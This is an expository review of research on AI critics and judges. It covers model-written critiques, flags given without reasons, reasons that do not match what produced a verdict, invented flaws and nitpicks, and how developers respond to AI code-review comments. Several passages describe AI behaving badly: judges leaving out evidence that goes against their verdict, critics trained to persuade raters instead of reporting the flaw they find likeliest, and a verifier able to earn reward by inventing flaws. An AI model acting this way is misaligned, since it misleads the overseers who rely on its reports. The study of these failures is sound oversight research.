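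Models may also leave out inconvenient evidence when they have no incentive to deceive. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) asked AI judges to list the evidence for and against real-world claims and then give a verdict. For some claims, the correct verdict was that the evidence conflicted. When the judges chose one side of such a claim anyway, their own lists usually included evidence for the other side, though this was less common for the two open-weight models, at 47% and 35% of such cases. A rater who saw only the verdict and the reasons for it might never learn about the opposing evidence. Showing the rater the whole list would fix that but add to their reading, which may be why the debate in Jain and colleagues' study failed.

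## What models can flag but not explain

Language models can be better at telling that a piece of work is flawed than at explaining what is wrong with it. A critic may therefore leave out evidence because it can't explain the flaw, and its bare flag may carry information that a written critique lacks. This is the best argument for showing judges flags without reasons. It rests mostly on a June 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, one of the first large tests of whether model-written critiques help raters.

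### Detecting a flaw and describing it

Saunders and colleagues trained their models to write short summaries that answer a question about a text, and then to do three related jobs:

- *Critiqueability*: given the question and the answer, say yes or no to whether the answer contains a flaw.
- *Critique*: given the same material, write down what is wrong.
- *Helpfulness*: given a critique as well, say yes or no to whether it is valid and useful.

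For the yes-or-no tasks, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" to get a score between 0 and 1. The critiqueability score is a bare flag expressed as a number. A single model learned all the tasks together, so if it could recognise a mistake in one task, it should have been able to recognise it in the others.

Labelers who saw the written critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone, though most of the additional flaws were minor. On summaries that the model had written, labelers found something to criticise 54% of the time without assistance and 78% of the time with it, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The labelers' critiques were about as sound with assistance as without. People who had written deliberately misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques of their summaries valid, and 73% of the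 unassisted ones.

### How to compare a score with a paragraph

To find out whether the models detected more than they described, Saunders and colleagues needed a common yardstick for a number and a piece of prose. They used both to choose between two answers to the same question:

1. The model writes two answers.
2. To test detection, the researchers keep the answer that the critiqueability score rates as less likely to be flawed.
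3. To test explanation, the model writes a critique of each answer, people judge how severe each valid critique is, and the researchers keep the answer with the milder one.
4. People rate the answers that each method kept.

If the score picks the better answer more often than the critiques do, it contains information that the critiques leave out. Both answers respond to the same question, so recognising hard questions can't improve the score's accuracy.

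On the summaries, the score picked better answers than the critiques did, by about the same margin for small and large models. OpenAI concluded that the models can detect some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". In tests on four artificial tasks, the score beat the critiques on logic formulas but did worse on addition and reading comprehension. On most of these tasks, the gap may have narrowed as models got larger, but Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that larger models would close it.

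The test favours critiques in one respect, because the model can offer a doubtful complaint and let a person reject it. Nobody corrects the score in this way, which makes its lead on summaries more impressive.

But a model can score well at flagging flawed answers without detecting the flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a labeler's writing style and guess that this labeler's answers are often faulty. Its flags would be right more often than chance, but a judge who searched for the flaw would be looking for something the model never detected.

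Training may also pull a critic's reports away from its best guess. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) make this argument about AI debaters in *FindTheFlaws*. A model may predict the next word of a document from patterns it can't list, and training to win debates may favour a less likely word that is easier to defend. Similarly, a critic trained to convince raters could report the flaw that is easiest to explain instead of the one it thinks most likely. This is a conjecture that the study does not measure.

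### One digit or one clause

On the artificial tasks, a good critique can be short. In one example, the model adds 505579 and 900050 and gets 1505629. The critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The judge adds 5 and 9 in that column, sees that nothing carries over from the right, and can reject the answer without checking any other digit.

The logic task gives a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables, and asks for values that make every clause true. In the example, the model sets g to true and both f and a to false. The critique names the clause "not g, or f, or a". The judge looks up the three values and finds that none makes the clause true, whereas solving the formula from scratch could mean trying a great many combinations.

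These critiques are purely checkable justifications, and a program judged them in place of a human. Every wrong answer to the logic task leaves at least one clause false, so a complete critique a few symbols long always exists. The models were still better at preferring the right answer than at naming the false clause. The gap between flagging and explaining therefore doesn't arise only because some flaws are hard to describe, since models sometimes fail to produce a good description that exists.

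### Naming the defect and passing the work

The written critique can also contain information that the verdict lacks. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026), three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) reviewed 90 patches, or proposed code changes, to the web framework Django. AI agents had written the patches, and all 90 had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong. Each model reviewed every patch at three settings for how much work to do before answering, which produced 495 reviews of wrong patches.

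The reviewers accepted the wrong patch in 290 of those reviews and rejected it in 205. They named the defect that made the patch wrong in 146 of the rejections and in the comments on 111 of the acceptances. So they accepted the patch in 43% of the 257 reviews that identified the defect. A judge who saw only the verdicts would not have learned about the defect from those 111 acceptances.

Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. The prompt told reviewers to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. The wrong patches mostly failed stricter tests derived from the official fix, and a later analysis suggested that for 32 of the 55 patches, the original bug report may not require what the failing test checks. A reviewer could notice the behaviour and decide that nobody had asked for anything else. Shen and colleagues did not determine how often this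 happened. Claude models also classified everything the reviews named, after the main results were known, and no person checked the classifications.

Even so, comments on an approved patch are worth reading, because a judge must know about a defect to disagree with the reviewer about whether it matters.

### Does the reason report what produced the flag?

The reason a model gives for a flag can be wrong about the work, or it can be accurate but unrelated to why the model raised the flag. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the output. Faithfulness is hard to observe directly, but a right verdict with a wrong reason is a warning sign, and recent studies find many such cases.

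Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, on 114 real security vulnerabilities and their repaired versions. They found that 30.3% of correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. GPT-5 graded the reasoning by comparing each stated cause with a diagnosis that human experts had verified, and it agreed with experts about 95% of the time on a sample. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a C function vulnerable but blamed a line that writes text without checking its length. The real fault was a different line that copied text unsafely. The model praised that line as good practice, so a developer who followed its explanation would probably fix the wrong one.

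Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, got a similar figure by asking people to grade critiques from an existing benchmark. The critics gave the right verdict on 81.3% of the answers, but about a third of those critiques (26.0% of the total) had poor analysis. *FindTheFlaws* reports a higher rate for GPT-4's arguments about programs, where annotators found problems in 323 of 648 arguments for the correct verdict. But the researchers had chosen half of the programs because GPT-4 had missed their bugs, and they had often told it which side to argue, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary critiques.

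These findings are about accuracy, but in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing faithfulness. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 both the vulnerable and the repaired version of 64 functions. Each model called both versions "vulnerable" in 33% to 58% of pairs. If a model flags both versions, the repaired defect probably didn't cause the flag, even if the explanation cites it. This isn't proof, because a repaired function may contain some other flaw.

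Hu and colleagues also report that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. In their breakdown by model, only Claude Sonnet 5 comes near that figure. For the other three models, 19% to 28% of responses relied on claims that nobody could check from the code supplied.

Shen and colleagues found hints of another hidden influence, memory of the official fix. Given only the bug reports, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the official fixes' lines that didn't appear in the reports, so it had probably seen many of the fixes in training. Opus accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches (71%) in reviews where memory of the fix seemed decisive, compared with 54 of 117 (46%) in the rest. It may have approved patches because they resembled a fix it remembered. Another possible explanation is that the harder patches happened to have well-known fixes.

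A critic's flag can still be right when the reason given for it is false. Suppose that half of a critic's flags are right, that the reason for an invented flaw always fails a check, and that the reason for a real flaw fails 30% of the time, as Lu and colleagues' figure suggests. After a failed reason, the chance that the flag is right drops from 50% to 23%. If 80% of the critic's flags are right, it drops to 55%.

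### What to do with an unexplained flag

If a rater accepts an unexplained flag without checking it, the label just repeats the critic's score, which defeats the purpose of asking a person. The rater can instead look for the flaw, ask someone else or ask the critic for a reason.

Looking for the flaw makes sense when the flag points to a small part of the work and the rater knows the subject. Suppose a missed bug wastes 60 minutes, as in the earlier code review example, and the rater would find a real flaw half the time. If the flag is 50% likely to be right, the rater should spend up to 15 minutes looking. If a failed reason has cut that likelihood to 23%, the limit is about seven minutes, which may be enough to study one line but not a whole program.

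Searching for a flagged flaw and finding nothing doesn't show that the flag was wrong either. Saunders and colleagues' unassisted labelers found only 27% of planted flaws. If a rater who has seen a flag does no better, a fruitless search lowers the chance that the flag is right only from 50% to 42%.

A second judge is worth adding when the first lacks the expertise and a mistake would be serious, as with a security flaw, but the second opinion has to be independent. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews, none of the verdicts changed, so asking the same critic again may add nothing. A different model from the same family added a little. Opus at its medium setting rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at its high setting rejected 27. Together they caught only 34, while independent reviewers with those rates would have caught about 42. People disagree more. Saunders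 and colleagues' labelers agreed only about 75% of the time when they compared critiques, so a second rater will often produce a tie.

Asking the critic for a reason is usually the easiest option, and it should be tried first if the rater will probably be able to check the reason. But the timing of the request matters. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python programs met their requirements. Some prompts asked only for a verdict, others also asked for a reason, and others asked for a reason and a corrected program. The table shows the share of correct programs in one benchmark, MBPP, that each model wrongly rejected.

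| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and reason | Verdict, reason and fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o rejected far more programs when it had to give a reason, even though it gave its verdict first, so the written reason couldn't have shaped the verdict. It no longer accepted any buggy programs, but it had accepted only 3.7% of them before. In an even mix of correct and buggy programs, the share of its flags that are right would fall from 73% to 57%. Asking for a reason had almost no effect on Gemini and made Mistral less likely to reject correct programs, so the effect depends on the model.

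A rater can avoid the problem by having the critic list its flags first and then asking about each one in a separate request, so that the set of flags stays fixed. Jin and Chen did not test that order, and a reason written afterwards may be a rationalisation. That does little harm if the rater asks for something checkable, like the wrong digit or the false clause. If the critic can give only a general explanation, the rater should give the flag about as much weight as before.

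Some unexplained scores are useful without anyone having to believe them. A developer with thousands of answers and few raters can send those with the highest critiqueability scores for careful review, much as Google DeepMind's researchers left their fact-checker's least confident verdicts to people. Because the raters judge the work themselves, a false flag leads to one unnecessary review rather than a wrong label.

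## Invented flaws and nitpicks in AI critiques

A false flag does more harm when a rater reads it as a comment on the answer, because it can then change the rater's label. A critic's instructions, the information it can see, and the behavior its training rewards all contribute to false and trivial complaints.

### Why critics fault good work

The simplest reason AI critics invent flaws or nitpick is that people ask them to find something wrong. Saunders and colleagues' critic had to write a critique even when the summary was perfect. A prompt can allow "no problems" as an answer, but asking for flaws still suggests that there are some to find.

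Critics also often lack context. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined why language models rejected correct Java and Python functions. Some models flagged code they couldn't see, such as parts of Java's standard library, and in 19% of the wrong rejections the model had misread a statement. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran an error checker based on GPT-5 on published AI papers. In one paper, the text extraction software had dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as a mistake. In another, the checker reported that Z was not a vector of probabilities, although the paper defined it as one. Papers more often use other letters for such vectors, and Bianchi and colleagues think the checker relied on that convention.

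A critic may also have to guess what somebody meant. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of AI graders on university-level proofs, includes a problem that asks for a proof that two statements are equivalent, although the implication holds in only one direction. Some AI solvers gave a counterexample. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview wrote that one such solver's insight was better than the problem, but it deducted a tenth of the marks because "the prompt likely expected a proof of the equivalence". *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that rejected a valid proof because the proof used closed intervals to build a standard object and the verifier expected open ones, although the two constructions are equivalent. Other verifiers rejected valid proofs over nitpicks about omitted routine steps.

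A critic that makes more complaints will find more of the real flaws, so ratings that reward coverage can also reward false complaints. OpenAI's 2024 CriticGPT study documents this problem in detail.

### How contractors trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT is from the GPT-4 generation, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current critics, but developers still face the same trade-off. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to explain each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this.

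Planting bugs gave contractors a known error to look for. Without one, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse in automated tests.

The contractor then compared four critiques of the edited code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The rating form asked, on scales from 1 to 7:

- whether the critique caught the planted bug
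- whether it missed any other clear and severe problem
- whether it contained a nitpick
- whether it contained a "fake problem", meaning an invented flaw
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, compared with the others

The separate scales are useful because a critique can be right about a serious bug and wrong about something else. Contractors agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it contained nitpicks, so the nitpick ratings are less reliable.

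The reward model learned to predict only the overall rating. The researchers had told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, but each contractor decided how to weigh a false claim against the discovery of a real flaw. The critic therefore learned the average of the contractors' trade-offs.

This training made the critic more cautious. The critic made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but its critiques of ChatGPT's naturally occurring mistakes were sometimes less comprehensive. It had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Most of its training examples contained a bug, so it had few chances to learn when to report nothing.

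### Buying coverage with a length bonus

To get longer critiques without retraining, McAleese and colleagues added a search that runs when the critic writes. Each comment in a critique begins by quoting a passage of the answer, which the researchers call a highlight. The search works like this:

1. Force the critic to start a highlight, and sample four continuations.
2. Keep the two that the reward model scores highest.
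3. Force each of these to start another highlight, and sample four continuations of each.
4. Repeat until there have been four rounds, which gives 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidate critiques.
5. Choose the candidate with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

The length modifier is the amount of predicted quality that the developer will give up for one more highlighted passage. Suppose one candidate critique has a reward score of 2.0 and two highlights, and another has a score of 1.5 and five highlights. With a modifier of 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 2.0, so the shorter critique is chosen. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 2.6 and 3.0, so the longer one is chosen.

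McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers, which produced averages of two, three, four and five highlights per critique. Longer critiques covered more of the real problems but also contained more spurious claims. Likewise, models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. CriticGPT offered a better trade-off than ChatGPT, even when ChatGPT used the same search.

They chose the setting with four highlights for their main results, but they don't know which setting is best for RLHF, because testing each one in a full training run was too expensive. The best setting presumably also depends on the raters. Experts can discard false comments, so they might benefit from a long critique that would mislead raters who accept most of the critic's comments.

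### Critics, people and teams

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with natural errors. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues think people caught fewer mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they didn't know particular libraries and some bugs were difficult.

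CriticGPT invented flaws and nitpicked at lower rates than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call its rates "quite high". People did both far less often.

Some contractors worked in teams with CriticGPT, receiving its critique as a first draft that they could edit. They often left its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added new ones. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented flaws and nitpicks, but still more than critiques by people working alone. CriticGPT alone did not achieve as good a combination of comprehensiveness and few invented flaws and nitpicks at any setting of its length modifier.

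Human review removed some but not all of the false comments. The contractors were experienced, could run the code and usually spent most of an hour on a task, so raters with less time would probably miss more of them.

In a harder test, contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running either. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help. The researchers had sampled many answers to find suitable pairs but wrote only one critique of each solution, and they suspect they put too little effort into finding the bugs.

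### Did the critiques find flaws or create them?

The trade-off makes the study's result on "flawless" answers hard to interpret. Reviewers found a serious problem in these answers 24% of the time with a critique and 6% without one. The reviewers with critiques may have seen worse answers, found real flaws that other people miss, or believed in flaws that don't exist.

How much selection could explain depends on how many answers CriticGPT criticised. Suppose the unaided raters were right about their 6%, and CriticGPT criticised all of those answers. If it criticised a quarter of all the "flawless" answers, 24% of the criticised ones would be bad, and the critiques need not have changed anybody's mind. If it criticised half of them, selection would account for 12% at most, and the rest would have to come from reading the critiques.

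Reviewers may have lowered their ratings because the critiques identified real flaws, invented others, or did both. CriticGPT found planted bugs that contractors missed, so it probably found some real flaws here too. But contractors in the team experiment left invented flaws in their critiques, so reviewers probably believed some here. Most of these tasks also did not involve code, which CriticGPT was trained on. Independent experts could separate the two effects by checking the lowered ratings without knowing which reviewers had seen a critique.

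In the other 76% of cases, the reviewer did not think the critique had identified a serious problem. Some of those critiques may have been right, but a rater who treated every critique as serious would have disagreed with the reviewers about three times out of four.

McAleese and colleagues also found that prioritising the answers whose critiques scored highest on the reward model was an easy way to get critiques that were more likely to catch a problem and less likely to contain an invented one.

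### Rates in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies measure invented flaws in two ways. Some give a critic good work and count how often it reports a flaw. Others count how many of a critic's flags are wrong, a number that also depends on how much bad work the critic sees.

Shen and colleagues also had their Claude reviewers judge 35 correct patches at each effort setting. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested AI verifiers on 11 valid proofs and 10 flawed ones. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined the mistakes of ProofGrader, a grader based on OpenAI's o3. Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of their GPT-5 tool's flags by hand.

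| Work under review | Critic | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct code patches | Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected 6% at every setting |
| Correct code patches | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Rejected 6% to 9% |
| Correct code patches | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rejected 6% to 20% |
| Valid research-level proofs | Agent that confirms each flaw | Failed to verify 3 of 11 |
| Solutions to proof problems | ProofGrader (o3) | Marked 12.2% too low by more than a point |
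| Published AI papers | GPT-5 checker | 53 of 316 flags were false (17%) |

**Code.** These rejection rates are much lower than those Jin and Chen found for short programs. Shen and colleagues used newer models that could run the code, and they prompted reviewers to reject a patch only for a problem that matters, so it is unclear which difference lowered the rates most.

Of the 27 wrong rejections in their study, 18 described a real defect that the official fix shares and only one claimed a defect that doesn't occur, according to the Claude models that classified the reviews.

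Even a low rejection rate can produce many false alarms when most patches are good. If one patch in six is wrong, about 65% of Opus's rejections at its medium setting would be right, but only 27% of Haiku's.

Ordinary language-model verifiers raised pedantic objections to the 11 valid proofs. The agent that confirmed each suspected flaw before reporting it did better, and it also caught all ten flawed proofs. But with so few valid proofs, its true failure rate on valid proofs could be anywhere from about 10% to 57%.

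One of its three failures shows how hard it can be to decide whether a flaw is invented. A proof inverted numbers that could be zero under the problem's stated condition. The agent called this an error, but the human expert had assumed, without saying so, that the numbers are always positive in practice. A judge could reasonably call the agent's objection correct, a nitpick or wrong.

ProofGrader's figure is only an indirect measure of invented flaws, because a grader can mark a solution too low by exaggerating a real one. The grader also scored 10.8% of solutions more than a point too high, so it was not consistently harsh.

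Bianchi and colleagues checked every flag an AI tool raised in 60 published papers. They found that 17% were false, 56% were real but minor, and 27% were real mistakes that might affect a paper's results or mislead a reader. The tool's precision is therefore 83% for any mistake but only 27% for mistakes that matter. The reviewers were members of the research team and may have been persuaded by the complaints they were judging, which would raise both figures.

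The tool flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 papers, and 4.7 per paper on average. The share of papers that contain a mistake could be lower. If 17% of the flags were false and spread randomly across papers, about half of all papers would get at least one false flag, even if they had no mistakes.

Bianchi and colleagues say their checker's reasoning made it fairly easy to spot false flags caused by text extraction. A critique that quotes the formula with the missing square root lets the reader compare it with the page and reject the flag in seconds, whereas a bare flag would send them to check the mathematics.

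The critics in these studies were looking for faults. False complaints may be rarer in ordinary discussion. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined 1,987 substantive comments by people and AI reviewers on instruction files for coding agents, and confirmed only 25 as false.

### Tests with known errors

Researchers can plant errors in good work and count how many a critic finds. Bianchi and colleagues' tool found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. But this method doesn't measure invented flaws, because a complaint about something other than the planted error could be false or a real mistake that nobody knew about. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a benchmark with 100 planted errors, acknowledges that it can measure recall but not precision.

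To measure both, a dataset needs work that experts have confirmed is correct, and flawed work with a description of each error. FindTheFlaws, by Recchia and colleagues, provides these in five datasets covering medicine, mathematics and science, programming, and the constructed language Lojban, with some material on law. The researchers first ask a model whether a solution is correct, then test whether it can identify the error the experts found.

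In the medical dataset, where AI models had written the solutions, the best model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.94 out of 1 for recognising correct solutions. In 80% of the flawed solutions, it also identified the error that experts had found. A clinician who did the same tasks scored 0.55 and found the error 34% of the time.

On graduate-level science questions, the best scores were 0.80 for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and 69% for identifying the first error. A model that called every solution correct would score 0.67 on the first task, so 0.80 is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini on the first task but worse at identifying the errors. A model that fails to name the error may have missed it, invented another or pointed to a different real error. A Claude model decided whether each answer matched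 the experts' description, and it could also have favoured some ways of describing an error.

### Training a second model to check the critic

Developers can use another model, rather than a person, to reject invented flaws. Bianchi and colleagues' tool used a second GPT-5 pass to remove complaints it classified as false, so the 17% is what remained after that check.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, made such a check part of training. They wanted a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). Experts had scored a set of proofs, and the verifier's reward depended on how close its score came to theirs:

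score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

A verifier can earn this reward by inventing a flaw. Suppose step 3 of a proof contains a fatal error, so the experts give it 0. A verifier that misses the error, invents a problem in step 7 and scores the proof 0 gets the full reward of 1, and training then encourages it to do the same. This works only for flawed proofs, since a verifier that invents a fatal flaw in a perfect proof gets a reward of 0.

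To close it, Shao and colleagues had experts score the verifier's written analyses, and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the verifier's score. The verifier's reward became

format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's score

The format reward only checks that the answer has the required parts. If the meta-verifier gives the example's analysis a score of 0, the whole reward is now 0, even though the verifier scored the proof correctly.

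The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's accuracy at scoring proofs stayed the same, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change. But the meta-verifier produced the quality scores, and the verifier was trained to score well with it. Some of the gain may come from analyses that get higher scores without being better. The meta-verifier was also rewarded only for giving the right score, so its own training has the same loophole it was meant to close in the verifier's.

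Shao and colleagues also used the two models to label new proofs. They generated many analyses of each proof. When an analysis reported a problem, the meta-verifier assessed that analysis several times, and they kept it only if a majority of the assessments confirmed it. A proof got a low score only if enough confirmed analyses gave it that score. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and they report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

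Checking each complaint lets a developer run the verifier many times to find more real flaws without accepting most of the false ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a verifier invents a fatal flaw in a sound proof 20% of the time. With eight independent analyses, the chance that at least one does so is 83%. If the meta-verifier catches 90% of these inventions, the chance that at least one gets through drops to 15%, and the chance that two do is about 1%. But the analyses come from the same model and probably share some mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

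FindTheFlaws includes a test of how well models can do the meta-verifier's job. Models read an argument about whether a program is correct and must say whether the argument is sound and, if it isn't, what is wrong with it. On arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, the best model identified the problem in 40% of cases and a human expert in 26%. The low human figure suggests that some of these cases are ambiguous. The DeepSeek reward missed the same kind of case, where the critic is right that the work is flawed but wrong about why.

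## How often people accept false or trivial critiques

A developer can filter out some invented flaws before anyone sees them, but judges have to catch the rest. It is hard to say how often judges miss them, because studies use "acceptance" for three different events: a rater lowers the work's score, an author changes the work, or a person says the critique is right. None of these proves the flaw was real.

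People could accept the false claim that "/safedir/../etc/passwd" gets past GPT-4's path check in three ways. A rater who believes it lowers the program's score. A developer who doubts it might still add a line that refuses any path containing two dots, because that is quicker than arguing. The comment then counts as acted on, although the program was already safe from that attack and still wrongly opens "/safedir_backup/notes.txt". A colleague who remembers the attack from a security course might reply "good catch" without noticing the function call that makes the claim false.

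How often people accept flags depends on the critic's precision, p, as well as on H and F, the shares of right and wrong flags that they accept:

acceptance rate = pH + (1 − p)F

Field studies usually measure only the share of comments people act on, which doesn't show how many were right. OpenAI's developers changed their code after 52.7% of comments. If they acted on 60% of the right comments and none of the wrong ones, about 88% of the comments were right. If they acted on 90% of the right comments and 40% of the wrong ones, only about 25% were right, and they made more than half of their changes in response to wrong comments.

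### What developers do with AI review comments

OpenAI published that figure in December 2025 for a reviewer trained as part of its GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max models. Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. The reviewer may be right less often about Codex's code, or people may be less willing to rework code they didn't write.

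OpenAI takes the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer isn't more lenient toward code from the same underlying model. But the reviewer could still overlook more flaws in Codex's code, because authors can act only on the flaws it reports. Authors often made their changes with Codex's help, so going along with a doubtful comment took less effort. More than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive, but this counts only people who chose to react.

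Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied a much larger public sample of 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers left on 341 Python projects on GitHub. They counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked its discussion thread as resolved.

| Reviewer | Comments | Resolved | Resolved comments about functional defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
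| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | 18% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 88% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | 89% |

Copilot has the highest rate, but fewer than one in five of its resolved comments reported that the code did something wrong. About 22% suggested another way of writing the code and 20% concerned documentation. It takes little thought to accept a suggestion about the wording of a code comment, so some of Copilot's lead may come from minor points. (A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted the comments into categories. It agreed substantially with human labels on a sample of 100.)

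Resolution rates also vary a lot between studies. Cynthia and colleagues cite earlier work by Goldman and colleagues in which 60% to 70% of AI-written comments remained unresolved.

#### What an open thread means

Developers may leave a comment unresolved without having rejected it. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply, so for about 93% of them the thread doesn't show whether the developer disagreed, forgot or never read the comment. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the discussions that did take place.

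| Developer's response | Discussions |
| --- | --- |
| Accepted the comment or acted on it | 114 |
| Said that the code was intentional | 112 |
| Said that the comment was wrong | 67 |
| Disagreed with the comment or questioned it | 39 |
| Wanted more discussion | 36 |
| Passed the work to an AI agent or a colleague | 31 |
| Postponed the change | 25 |
| Called the problem an acceptable trade-off | 19 |
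| Said that the code already dealt with it | 12 |
| Dismissed the comment as worthless | 11 |
| Other | 4 |

In almost a quarter of these discussions, the developer had accepted the comment but left the thread open. In 79 discussions (17%), the developer said that the comment was wrong or that the code already handled the problem. One developer pointed out that the reviewer had asked for a check that was already there four lines further up, the same kind of mistake as the two-dot complaint. The study's title comes from the reply "No it isn't, go home copilot you're drunk". Cynthia and colleagues classed this reply as dismissing a low-value comment, but it also denies the claim, so the categories overlap a little.

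These counts record what developers believed, and nobody independently checked whether the developers were right. A developer who writes "false positive" may be dismissing a real bug.

#### Which comments lead to changes

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, looked at the code instead of the thread. They collected more than 22,000 comments by 16 AI review tools on GitHub and used a language model to judge whether each comment was valid and whether the code's author had addressed it. Results varied widely between tools. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were concise, contained code or came from a review that a developer had requested. Tools that commented on specific blocks of changed lines also did better than tools that commented on whole files or pull requests. 88% of the comments came from one tool, so the totals mostly describe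 that tool.

Cynthia and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer reviewers. A ready-made code change was the strongest predictor that someone would resolve a comment, while long and complex comments were less likely to be resolved. GitHub lets an author apply such a change directly, which makes a comment easier to accept but not necessarily easier to check. The same convenience would presumably make a fix for an invented flaw easier to accept too, but neither study measured this.

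### Whether the flaw went away

Even when the flaw is real and the author responds, the response may not fix it. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, argues that a closed thread or an edited line should not count as a repair, and that a repair can be undone later. In his example, a function that reads quantities accepts −3, although it should reject everything that isn't positive. The code then goes through four revisions:

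1. An author reformats the line. GitHub can now treat the comment as outdated, but the function still accepts −3.
2. An author adds a check that rejects negative numbers. The reviewer's own example now passes, but the function still accepts zero.
3. An author moves the check to a helper function and corrects it, which fixes the flaw.
4. An author edits the helper for another reason, and the function accepts zero again.

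If acceptance were measured by changed lines, the first revision would count as a success even though nothing had improved. Testing only the reviewer's example would count the second revision as a success and miss the relapse at the fourth.

Alenezi built artificial histories of this kind for 441 flaws in small Python programs and used tests to determine whether each flaw was present. A rule that treated a flaw as resolved once the commented line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the flaw was still there, a figure that matches Copilot's resolution rate only by coincidence. Checking until the first success caught none of the flaws that came back. Because Alenezi designed the histories to contain partial repairs and relapses, these figures show how such measures can fail, not how often they fail on GitHub. Companies nevertheless report resolution rates as results. Alenezi mentions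 a deployment at the appliance maker Beko where developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments.

### Wrong advice with a known answer

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that isolates how often judges accept invented flaws with and without reasons. Chen and colleagues' tutoring experiment came close, but they combined the results for good replies that GPT-4 had criticized with results for the opposite error. The following experiments measure how people respond to AI output that researchers know to be wrong, but they do not compare bare flags with reasoned ones.

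In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas tables. On each screen, participants saw a table and the AI's figure, without any reasons, and were asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the errors themselves, imitating the kinds of mistakes that language models make.

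How often people accepted a wrong figure depended on what they needed to know to see the error:

| Error in the AI's figure | Accepted |
| --- | --- |
| A slip such as two swapped digits | 18% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | about 23% |
| A number that broke the rules on what to count | 69% |

The rules were printed on every screen, so people could catch the last kind of error if they understood the rules. Difficulty understanding them also made people reject good advice. In one table the AI's figure was right, but seeing this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people got it right. Similarly, people who don't know an obscure library could accept a false critique about it or reject a correct one.

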